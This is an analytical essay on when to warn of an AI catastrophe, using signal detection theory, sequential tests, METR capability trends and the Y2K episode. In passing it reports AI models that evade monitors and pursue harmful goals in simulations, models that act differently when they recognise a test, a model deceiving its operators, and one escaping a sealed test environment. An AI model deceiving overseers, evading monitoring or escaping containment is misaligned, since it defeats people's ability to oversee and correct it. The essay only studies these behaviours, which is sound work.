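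Barnett found that when the two distributions overlap heavily, as in the first row of the table, the expected value has hardly any peak, and a low threshold is a good plan. Barnett then tested what happens if someone misjudges the odds of the disaster by a factor of 20. The test covered disasters from 1 to 100,000 times as costly as the response, with odds from 1 in 1,000 up to near certainty. Underestimating the odds could be much worse than overestimating them, especially for very unlikely but very bad disasters.

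Calculations from the figures in the table show that this result reverses when eL is small enough. With a d′ of 1, true odds of 1 to 99 and an eL of 1,000C, someone who underestimates the odds by a factor of 20 sets the cut-off so high that the hit rate falls to 43%, and loses an average of 4.9C compared with the best cut-off. Someone who overestimates them by the same factor warns almost every time but loses only 0.01C. If eL is 20C instead, underestimating the odds leads to almost no warnings but loses only 0.008C, because even the best cut-off saves little. Overestimating them leads to a false alarm rate of 80% and loses 0.62C.

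Barnett's result therefore holds only when a warning can avert much more than it costs. The model meets this condition for severe disasters because it assumes that action averts the whole loss. If L is 1,000C but a warning averts only 2% of it, eL is 20C and overestimating the odds is the worse mistake. Better evidence also reduces the penalty for underestimating the odds. When eL is 1,000C, a d′ of 3 shrinks that penalty from 4.9C to 0.7C.

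The model also assumes that a false alarm does no harm beyond that of the unnecessary response, so credibility is never lost. This is reasonable for sprinklers, which work just as well after a false alarm. But people who hear an alarm in 96.5% of the cases without danger would probably stop listening, and e would fall. The low threshold recommended for weak evidence may therefore be self-defeating if the warning has to persuade someone.

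### Capping the false alarm rate

When nobody can state the costs, or people can't agree on them, the warner can use a method that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. The warner sets the highest tolerable false alarm rate, then picks the rule with the highest hit rate within that limit. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best such rule is again a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. On an ROC curve, the warner finds the chosen false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and reads the hit rate off the curve above it. With a cap of 5%, the hit rate is 26% if d′ is 1, 64% if it is 2 and 91% if it is 3.

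The method needs no base rate, and setting the cut-off requires only examples without danger, which helps when there are many harmless examples and few disasters. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), on monitors of language models' output, accordingly defines the risk of a false alarm over safe outputs alone.

A cap on the false-alarm rate has to specify what counts as one opportunity for a false alarm, because even a low rate can produce many false alarms when there are many opportunities. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hazards they cannot see, with a cut-off tuned on recordings that contained no hazard. With a 1% cap, the system still raised 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, because it makes a new decision every few moments. (The test had only about six minutes of such driving, so this rate is based on about six alarms.)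 Similarly, if 1,000 AI researchers each had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm each year, the public would hear roughly ten false alarms a year.

The method doesn't really avoid the question of costs either. Kaivanto and Steel worked backward from the common scientific convention of accepting a 5% false alarm rate. With a d′ of 2, this rate is the best choice only if the right-hand side of the likelihood-ratio rule equals 3.63. If the base rate is 1%, that implies an eL of about 28C. They stress that these values would justify the convention but may not reflect anyone's actual reasons for adopting it.

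A cap chosen for convenience can therefore lead to large losses. If eL is really 1,000C, a 5% cap with a d′ of 2 misses 36% of real dangers and saves 6.3C on average, while ignoring the evidence and warning every time would save 9C. This kind of scientific caution is appropriate when a mistaken claim and a missed discovery do comparable harm, but it is poorly suited to preventing catastrophes.

### Measuring the signal without a catastrophe

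For AI, the evidence could be test results, incidents or trends in capability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, built something close to the single score the theory requires. They used 29 tasks to measure three things in each of 13 AI models: motives that conflict with what people intend, the ability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three results because they expect loss of control only when the motives and both abilities are present.

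To check the score, researchers ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure whenever a model achieved a harmful goal without being caught by a monitor. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect). For individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57.

This is good evidence that the score predicts behavior in simulations, although 13 models is a small sample. It doesn't provide a hit rate for real loss of control, which Huang and colleagues say nobody can safely observe. To estimate that rate, somebody would have to assume that the models that fail in the simulation are the same ones that would escape control outside it.

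One reason to doubt that assumption is that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes. Qian (2026) proved in *Removable Defects* that if a detector cannot distinguish safe cases from fatal ones, it lets both through at the same rate. In that case, d′ is 0 and no cut-off can help. Testers would be in this position if a dangerous model always recognized a test and always behaved well in it.

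Trends in capability have a different weakness. Rapid progress is very likely if AI is on course for catastrophe, but it is also likely if AI turns out to be safe and useful, so its likelihood ratio may be close to 1. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro in the simulations, although the two models had similar capabilities.

Incidents can mislead in the same way. Suppose a report that a model deceived its operators is 90% likely in a world where AI is heading for catastrophe and 60% likely in one where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the report raises a 1% probability of catastrophe to only about 1.5%. Coxon described fear among his colleagues. How much that fear should change an outsider's estimate similarly depends on how common it would be in laboratories whose work was safe.

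Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Nine independent signals, each with a d′ of 1, are together as informative as one with a d′ of 3. But signals about AI are often not independent. Several tests may share a flaw, such as the model being able to recognize them as tests, and frightened researchers may have all read the same arguments.

Qian observes that training a detector requires "labeled catastrophes", which are scarce and must come from history, simulation or other people's failures. Searches for alien civilizations have the same problem, since nobody has confirmed a signal from one. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) reports a test in which the researcher added artificial signals to radio telescope data and counted how many the detector found. It did best on two types of signal when they were faint, finding 41% of one and 53% of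 the other. At the same faint strength, it mistook one type of interference for a signal 63% of the time, compared with 2% when the interference was bright.

An AI laboratory could similarly train a model to hide a dangerous goal and check whether the laboratory's tests reveal it. The alien search shows the limits of this approach. Its measured rates depended heavily on which artificial signals the researcher chose, and the researcher warned that the bright signals might have been unlike anything in the detector's training data. A model deliberately made dangerous could likewise differ from one that became dangerous by accident.

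No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so there are many systems from which to estimate a false alarm rate, but the rate depends on what an analyst counts as a case. Glahn (2005), in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future*, raised this objection to using signal detection theory for tornadoes. Forecasters could have said "no tornado" on a practically unlimited number of occasions, so an analyst has to reduce them to a plausible number. Brooks and Correia assumed that tornadoes made up a tenth of the situations in which forecasters considered a warning, and acknowledged that the figure was arbitrary. For AI, an analyst could count every model, every year or every new technology that people have feared, and would get a different false alarm rate each time. If the question is whether AI is on course to kill everyone, there is only one case, and its outcome is still unknown.

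Measurement can therefore replace judgment more fully for some dangers than for others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is now robust empirical evidence about harms from AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, while evidence about risks from future capabilities relies on modeling, laboratory studies and theory. A warner may be able to estimate hit and false alarm rates for cyberattacks from experience, but has to use judgment to set the likelihood ratio for extinction. The rule still makes that judgment easier to examine, because the warner must say what they would expect to see if AI were safe. Evidence that would be just as likely if AI were safe gives no additional reason to warn.

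## Whether to warn now or wait for better evidence

A researcher whose evidence is too weak to justify a warning today can look again next month. Even a researcher whose evidence is strong enough may prefer to wait, because new evidence could show that there is no danger and prevent a false alarm. But if the danger is real, waiting leaves less time to prevent the catastrophe. The cost-loss rule and the likelihood-ratio rule ignore this trade-off because they assume that the researcher decides only once.

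### The cost of waiting one period

Suppose a warner can either warn now or wait one period, learn for certain whether the danger is real, and warn only if it is. A later warning averts less harm, so let δ (delta) be the fraction of the benefit, eL, lost by waiting.

Warning now saves p·eL − C on average. Waiting saves p[(1 − δ)eL − C], because the warner pays C only if the danger is real but then averts less of the loss. Compared with warning now, waiting avoids an expected (1 − p)C in false alarms and gives up an expected pδeL in averted losses. It is the better choice only if

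δ < (1 − p)C/(p·eL).

Suppose p = 5% and eL = 100C. Warning now costs C and averts 5C on average, a net saving of 4C. Waiting saves 4.45C if the delay destroys 10% of the benefit, which is better than warning now, but only 3.45C if the delay destroys 30%, which is worse. The two choices are equal when the delay destroys 19%.

This limit shrinks as the danger becomes more probable or more severe. It is 4% if p is 20%, and 1.9% if p is 5% but eL is 1,000C. It grows with the cost of a false alarm, tripling to 57% if that cost is 3C instead of C.

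Being able to wait for better evidence also raises the warning threshold. The example's 1% break-even probability comes from comparing warning now with never warning. If waiting would settle the matter but lose 10% of the warning's benefit, warning now is best only if p is above about 9%. If waiting would lose half the benefit, the threshold is about 2%. Someone who thinks a danger is probable enough to justify a warning can therefore be right to delay the warning if the answer will arrive soon.

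### When waiting does not settle the question

Another month of evidence about AI is unlikely to settle whether a catastrophe is coming. In the table, p is still 5% and eL is still 100C, but waiting brings only evidence with a given discriminability, to which the warner applies the best cut-off.

| What the warner learns by waiting | Largest δ at which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| The truth | 19% |
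| Evidence with a d′ of 3 | 14% |
| Evidence with a d′ of 2 | 8% |
| Evidence with a d′ of 1 | 0.8% |

Waiting for evidence with a d′ of 1 is almost pointless. A miss would be so harmful that the warner would still warn in 87% of the cases without danger, so waiting would prevent few false alarms.

Weak evidence is a poor reason to wait unless better evidence is expected. A researcher who says "it's too early to tell" should be able to name the test or event that will make it possible to tell, and say roughly when it will happen.

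A warning can also bring out evidence that waiting would not. Coxon's posts prompted Hubinger and Marks to state their own views in public. Outsiders might otherwise have learned of those views much later.

### Wald's sequential test

Most warners can wait more than once. The statistician Abraham Wald published a rule for this situation in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. It extends Neyman and Pearson's method to evidence that arrives piece by piece. The warner multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the evidence so far, warns if the product rises to an upper limit, dismisses the danger if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise keeps watching. If α is the highest tolerable false alarm rate and β the highest tolerable miss rate, the rule is to warn when

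LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ ≥ (1 − β)/α,

and to dismiss the danger when the product is at or below β/(1 − α). Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that the test is optimal. On average it needs the fewest observations of any test with the same error rates.

Suppose that a report of a deceptive AI model, like those in the previous section, appears in 90% of months if AI is heading for catastrophe and in 60% if it is not. Each month with a report multiplies the product by 1.5, and each month without one divides it by 4. With α at 1% and β at 10%, the limits are 90 and about 0.1. The warner would need 12 consecutive months with reports before warning, but could dismiss the danger after two consecutive months without any. A month without a report is stronger evidence than a month with one, because reports are common either way.

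This arithmetic assumes that each month's evidence is independent of the last. It also shows how slow the test can be when the evidence is weak. If waiting a year would lose more of the warning's benefit than avoiding false alarms is worth, the warner should speak before the product reaches the upper limit.

The test can still detect a problem much sooner than people do. David Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed in 2003 that a version of it could have helped to identify Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients, well before anyone did.

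### Detecting a change

Wald's test assumes that the danger is either present from the start or absent throughout. AI might be safe now and become dangerous later. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. A warner who accepts that judgment has to notice when systems gain those capabilities.

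Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, it began in factories, where Walter Shewhart plotted measurements on a chart and raised an alarm when one fell outside fixed limits. His method judged each measurement alone and was slow to catch small faults. E. S. Page improved it in the 1950s by adding up the evidence. His rule, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and gives a warning when it reaches a threshold. After the nth observation the total is

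Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log LRₙ).

The reset is important because the evidence is usually reassuring before the change. Without the reset, years of harmless observations would build up a large negative total, which signs of a new danger would have to cancel before they could trigger a warning.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, simulated a process whose average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, a change too small to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, the CUSUM rule detected the change 60 observations later, or two months later if the data were daily. With a threshold of 1, the rule would have reacted sooner, but it gave a false alarm at observation 112.

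Better evidence shortens the delay much more than a lower threshold does. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is roughly the natural logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the average evidence in each observation after the change. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the divisor is half the square of d′. With one observation a month and an average of 1,000 months between false alarms, the delay is about 14 months if d′ is 1 and about six weeks if d′ is 3. If d′ stays at 1, tolerating ten times as many false alarms shortens the delay only from 14 months to about nine.

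CUSUM uses no base rate. Albert Shiryaev's rule from the early 1960s does, and Veeravalli and Banerjee describe it as optimal when the date of the change is random and has the same probability, ρ (rho), in every period. The warner calculates the probability that the change has already happened and warns when it crosses a threshold. By Bayes' rule, the odds after each period are

new odds = LRₙ × (old odds + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

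If AI has a 1% chance of becoming dangerous each month, a warner who starts out certain that it is safe and learns nothing more should put the probability of danger above 5% after six months. So if nobody is testing, hearing nothing from the laboratories should not reassure the warner. But when each month brings evidence that is half as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, the probability settles at about 1%.

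Real delays vary widely around the average. In a simulation by Veeravalli and Banerjee, Shiryaev's rule with a threshold of 80% took about 500 observations to detect a change as small as the one above. These models also count any warning before the change as a false alarm, even if the danger arrives soon afterwards. That suits a factory, where stopping a working machine is wasteful, but it is harsh on someone who warns of a danger that is still developing.

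### How fast AI is changing

For AI, δ depends partly on how much the technology will change during a delay. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

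The horizon, meaning the length of tasks that AI models can do, was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If that rate continues, someone who waits a year to warn will face models that can do tasks ten times as long.

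The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the completion times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. That factor equals about four months of progress at the current rate, so it matters little to someone deciding whether to wait several years.

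A more serious doubt is whether the trend describes real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models managed in practice and 41 times as long as those Google's managed, and the gap was widening. METR also found models weaker at tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful.

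Even a perfect measure of capability would not reveal δ, the chance that the opportunity to act disappears during the wait, because a model's horizon can double without making a treaty any harder to negotiate. In the example with a limit of 19%, someone who puts the chance of losing the opportunity at 2% a month could wait about 10 months for a definite answer. At 5% a month, they should wait no more than four months.

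That chance could rise over time if AI speeds up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement) summarized a METR study of Anthropic. The study estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If the acceleration continues, a month's delay next year could be riskier than a month's delay now.

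### Does the evidence improve with time?

Waiting helps only if the evidence improves, and measurements of AI sometimes get worse as the models get better. Ajeya Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. But the model had solved so many of METR's tasks that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours in November was close to the original forecast, although it came from different tasks. Two more months of evidence had moved Cotra away from a forecast that now looks fairly good.

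The November figure also supports waiting. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and within about six months it had built harder tasks. Someone who put off judging capabilities in May would have had better data by the end of the year, though those data would still have been only weak evidence of danger.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers may adopt measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

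According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk. The 2026 edition adds that early measures can be harmful, and that ineffective ones can become entrenched. An unnecessary measure that nobody can repeal keeps imposing costs year after year, which raises the cost of a false alarm and makes a longer wait reasonable.

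One argument for acting early is that the harm from delay can multiply, while the harm from acting too soon only adds up. If infections in an epidemic double every four days, a government that delays a lockdown by 12 days will face eight times as many infections, whereas one that starts 12 days too soon adds only 12 days of lockdown. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, use a pandemic to explain why the case for intervention can weaken as the evidence strengthens. Lockdowns and border closures are far more effective before a disease has spread too widely to contain, even though officials know less about it then. They suggest that AI could follow the same pattern if its effects spread quickly from one system to another.

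The comparison is most convincing for things that spread or that nobody can take back. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) cannot recall them, so a warning a day after publication may avert far less harm than one a day before. The comparison is less convincing for risks that stay inside a few laboratories, where officials could still intervene later. The losses from early action can also compound, because a rule that slows a growing technology forgoes benefits that would have grown, such as medical discoveries that lead to others.

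There is also a good case for waiting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks), accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. Later evidence may show that a worry was unfounded, or that the protections researchers worked on were infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. The plan also assumes that capabilities do not usually jump suddenly if the resources put into AI grow smoothly. If that is right, weaker models should show some signs of what stronger ones will do. But the plan rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe.

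How much weight this case deserves depends on whether governments can reverse their measures. Kolt and colleagues observe that the European Union's AI Act will be difficult to amend as a whole, although it includes ways to update key provisions. By contrast, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. A warner could therefore ask for easily reversed measures on fairly weak evidence and strengthen the warning as the evidence grows. But a government may reverse such measures before the danger arrives, which lowers e.

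### How much lead time is useful

Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. Evidence from tornadoes suggests that the benefit of longer lead times can level off. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied more than 18,000 American tornadoes between 1986 and 2002. According to Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, they found that advance warning reduced expected injuries by about 32%. Deaths fell as lead times rose to about 15 minutes, but seemed to be higher with longer lead times than with no warning.

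Only about 300 of the tornadoes caused any deaths, and Simmons and Sutter attributed the reversal to a few very severe storms. Forecasters almost always give long notice of such storms because they last longest and are easiest to detect, but the storms still kill many people. The reversal therefore does not mean that long warnings cause deaths. Simmons worried that extra time might tempt people to flee in their cars, where they are more likely to die than at home, but the data did not record how the victims died. He recommended building safe rooms and did not want forecasters to stop trying to lengthen lead times.

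The benefit probably levels off because reaching a basement takes only minutes. In the British flood surveys, where residents had to move furniture and other belongings, those with more than eight hours' notice still saved more than those with less. Useful lead time depends on how long the response takes, and for AI that could be years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. At METR's current rate, time horizons would double about eleven times in that much time. A treaty could take longer, because rival countries would have to agree on it and find ways to check each other's compliance.

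Waiting does more harm when the response takes longer. Suppose that if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, it is equally likely to do so at any time in the next 10 years, and that a new law averts it only if the law takes effect first. If passing the law takes four years, the law would cover the last six of the ten years after a warning today, but only the last five after a warning a year from now. Waiting a year thus loses a sixth of the benefit, or 17%, which is just under the 19% limit in the first example. If passing the law takes five years, waiting loses 20%, which is over the limit, so the warner should speak now.

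The same wait would reduce the benefit of an emergency order that takes effect at once by only 10%. Someone who wants a treaty therefore has less time to gather evidence than someone who wants an emergency order, even if both expect the catastrophe on the same date.

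## When an unfulfilled warning counts as a false alarm

Suppose a researcher warns of a catastrophe instead of waiting, and no catastrophe follows. Critics will probably say the researcher cried wolf. They could mean several things by that, not all of which are reasons to trust the researcher less.

### Five reasons why nothing may have happened

A warning can go unfulfilled for several reasons. The boy in Aesop's fable was lying, but Katja Grace, who defended frequent wolf warnings, points out that people now say "crying wolf" of anyone who is openly alarmed about something that turns out fine, with little suggestion of deceit. An honest warner can misjudge the evidence, for example by announcing a 50% chance of disaster when the evidence supports 1%. A warner can also judge the evidence well and announce a 5% chance, in which case no disaster will follow 19 times in 20. In other cases,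 people hear the warning and prevent the disaster, or the predicted date has not yet arrived.

| Why there has been no catastrophe | Outcome | Proper effect on the warner's credibility |
|---|---|---|
| The warner lied | Usually a false alarm | Large loss |
| The warner misjudged the evidence | Usually a false alarm | Some loss |
| The danger was unlikely, and the warner said so | False alarm | Very small loss |
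| People acted on the warning and prevented it | Hit | Gain |
| The date has not passed | Not yet known | None yet |

People tend to judge warners by whether the catastrophe occurred, but in all of these cases it didn't. To tell the cases apart, a listener has to find out what the warner really believed, what the evidence supported at the time, and what would have happened if nobody had responded.

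There is fairly good evidence that the AI warnings of September 2026 were not lies. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested. Ball (2026) dismissed the warnings in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* but accepted that both Coxon and Hubinger were sincere.

### The millennium bug

The Y2K bug is a popular example of a technological disaster that never came, and people still disagree about why it didn't. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. In the late 1990s, engineers and officials warned that computers might fail worldwide on January 1, 2000. Organizations spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs, and almost nothing serious went wrong when the date arrived.

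John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's Y2K response, said soon afterwards that without the last two years of work "the world as we knew it would end". The economist John Quiggin disagreed in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He observed that people could always credit an absence of trouble to the repairs, so he looked at places that had made few. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy around the new year, but the country came through unharmed. Unprepared small businesses and schools also had few problems or none. Quiggin concluded that most of the money was wasted and that, outside a few critical systems, fixing things when they failed would have been cheaper.

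According to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, software patches spread around the world, so the people who prepared also protected those who did not. If so, Italy's experience doesn't show what would have happened if no one had prepared. Quiggin had considered a similar argument and replied that borrowed solutions could not have saved Italy if, as the warners claimed, engineers had to check huge numbers of devices one by one.

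Both sides may be right, but about different machines. An engineer recalls in Gulf Times that 10% of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999, and that Visa asked banks to stop issuing such cards until the machines worked. Engineers had found this fault before they repaired it, so there is little need to guess what would have happened without the repair, and the warning was a hit for business software like this.

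The Y2K warning about chips inside lifts, vehicles and factory equipment was mostly a false alarm. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of these chips would fail. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The committee still considered the spending justified, given what was known earlier. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, likewise compared the spending to fire insurance, which is not wasted just because the house doesn't burn down.

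Insurance can be overpriced, however, and Quiggin argued that the evidence had changed by mid-1999. The consultants Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, because many systems handle dates in advance, which implied about twice as many failures in 2000. But no critical system failures were reported in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. If he was right, the warning was sound in 1998 but a misjudgment when people repeated it unchanged a year later.

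It also matters whose warning is being judged. Some survivalists expected civilization to collapse. The Senate committee had already rejected such predictions in March 1999 while insisting that the problem was real, according to Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*. People who remember Y2K as a single failed prophecy are blaming the committee for predictions it tried to correct.

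A global AI catastrophe would leave no country to serve as a comparison, as Italy did. If governments paused AI development and nothing terrible followed, supporters would credit the pause, opponents would call it unnecessary, and nobody could observe what would have happened without it. Evidence like that from the card machines could still help. If testers used the pause to examine a model that a company had been about to release and found that it was hiding a dangerous goal, that would be good evidence that the warning was a hit.

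### Near misses and over-warnings

Weather researchers have names for some of the outcomes between a hit and a false alarm. Lindsey Barnes and colleagues proposed a scheme that includes near misses, such as a tornado passing just outside the warned area, and over-warnings, such as a storm arriving weaker than forecast. Y2K as a whole fits the over-warning category, since the faults were real but much less serious than many people had predicted.

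Near misses are harder to recognize in AI than in weather forecasting, where a forecaster can measure how far a tornado passed from a town. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to an OpenAI model that had got out of a supposedly sealed test and into the data platform Hugging Face. Someone who shares Coxon's fears might call that a near miss. But Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed poor security. Engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and they could have shut it down at any time if they had been paying attention. Whether this was close to a catastrophe depends on what a more capable model would have done in the same position, which the two sides already disagreed about.

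### Warnings that should usually go unfulfilled

Like the cost-loss rule, Grace's argument implies that most good warnings will go unfulfilled, and she objects to treating this as shameful. People had asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf over some earlier GPT model. She recalled no such warning and probably hurried to say so, but she came to think that this answer made matters worse, because it implied that even one unfulfilled warning would have been shameful. People who believe that will hold back their only warning until nobody can deny the danger.

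*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, by Kat Woods, makes the same point as a story. On the first day the boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come, see no wolf and call him an alarmist. On the second day only some of them come, and again there is no wolf. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. Woods concludes that people should expect many false alarms before a catastrophe, and that these are only weak evidence against it. She gives the example of pandemics, where earlier scares over SARS and H1N1 left people skeptical before COVID-19. (H1N1 did become a pandemic in 2009, but a milder one than many had feared, so it was closer to an over-warning.)

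The parable is a little unfair to the villagers, because the wolf arrives so soon. If the boy's 5% is accurate, the chance of a wolf within three warnings is only 14%, and the villagers should expect to run up the hill about 20 times for each wolf. A commenter on the parable pointed out that the boy's shout is also ambiguous. He might mean that there is a 5% chance of a wolf on any evening, and then the villagers should build a fence instead of running out. Or he might shout whenever he thinks there is a 5% chance that a wolf is already there, and they would learn to ignore him as people ignore car alarms. Coxon and Hubinger gave the first kind of warning.

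Grace recognizes that any alarmist could use her argument as a defense. Someone who gives every fear a 5% probability can explain away any number of years in which none comes true. She proposes collecting large records of a person's or movement's predictions and scoring them.

### What a track record can prove

A short record of rare events proves little. Suppose a warner gives a 5% chance of disaster each time, and a critic thinks the true rate is 0.5%. The chance that ten independent warnings all go unfulfilled is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, if the warner is right, and 0.995¹⁰, or 95%, if the critic is right. Ten unfulfilled warnings therefore favor the critic by only about 1.6 to 1. A listener who first thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the critic a 61% chance.

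Sixty unfulfilled warnings favor the critic by about 16 to 1, which raises the chance that the critic is right from 50% to 94%. But a single fulfilled warning favors the warner by 10 to 1, enough to cancel about 50 unfulfilled ones. If three of the sixty come true, as the warner would expect, the record favors the warner by about 70 to 1.

When warnings go unfulfilled, scoring discredits a warner who kept saying that disaster was likely much faster than one who kept saying only that it was possible. If the warner says 50% each time and the critic says 5%, five unfulfilled warnings favor the critic by about 25 to 1.

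Few records about AI are long enough. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyzes five cases, including the optimistic plans of the 1956 Dartmouth conference and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of the field. Only one, Steve Omohundro's argument about the drives AI systems would develop, was a warning of danger.

The calculation also assumes that the warnings are independent, and AI warnings mostly are not. The researchers and executives who spoke up after Coxon all warned about much the same thing. If ten people each give a 5% chance of one catastrophe and it doesn't happen, the record favors the critic by about 1.05 to 1, the same as for a single warning. Someone who says every January that AI may destroy humanity by 2036 has also given only one warning. Even warnings about different AI models may share an assumption,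 such as that a sufficiently capable AI will resist control. If that assumption is false, a critic who counts each warning as a separate failure is counting the same mistake several times.

Nobody would survive to see a warning of human extinction come true, so anyone looking back will find that all such warnings went unfulfilled, however good or bad the warners' judgment was. Philosophers disagree about what survivors can learn from this. Some think they can learn nothing, since they could not have observed any other result. Others reply that survival is evidence of lower danger because it is less likely when the danger is great, just as a prisoner who survives a firing squad has reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. On either view, no warner can build a record of extinction warnings that came true, so listeners have to judge warners by their other predictions.

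### Have AI warners cried wolf?

AI is a recent addition to a long list of feared catastrophes. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilization, and that the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably toward nuclear war. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that people have expected technology to destroy civilization so often, and the ideas have spread in such similar ways, that these predictions probably follow a common pattern, whatever the merits of each one.

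Mueller's list deserves some weight because most of its examples are predictions of war. People could have survived to see those come true, so their failure is more informative than the failure of extinction warnings. An outsider who can't assess the technical arguments about AI could reasonably lower their estimate of the base rate because of the list. But Mueller chose alarms that failed. Someone else could list dangers people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline, and neither list would show how often alarms are right.

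Some of Mueller's examples may also be warnings that worked. He quotes with approval the *New York Times*'s view that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If fear of nuclear war helped produce that restraint, some of the people who spread the fear deserve credit. Morgenthau doesn't, because he said nothing could prevent the war.

Jones accuses the AI industry of a history of false alarms about mass unemployment, loss of control and "unimaginable risks", and says none of these has happened. The link for "unimaginable risks" goes to a news report on the statement about extinction that industry leaders signed in May 2023. That statement gave no date. Jones also lists failed promises, including Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would be gone within two years. These promises support the critics' case even though they aren't warnings, because people who overestimate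 how fast technology will deliver benefits may also overestimate how soon it will become dangerous.

Very few predictions of an AI catastrophe gave a date that has passed. Critics often mention GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019, but the company was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, so that forecast could remain open until 2043. Coxon's posts referred to the end of the decade, and Hubinger's estimate runs to September 2036. In the heading of his reply to Coxon, Marcus denied that AI would kill all humans by 2030, but Coxon had said only that it could.

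At least one warning clearly failed, though it was about nanotechnology rather than AI. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later developed many of the main arguments about AI risk, argued in the late 1990s that nanotechnology would probably arrive suddenly by 2010 and cause human extinction by default. Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time and has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002. Garfinkel thinks the prediction still counts because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one about AI and because Yudkowsky helped found an organization based on it.

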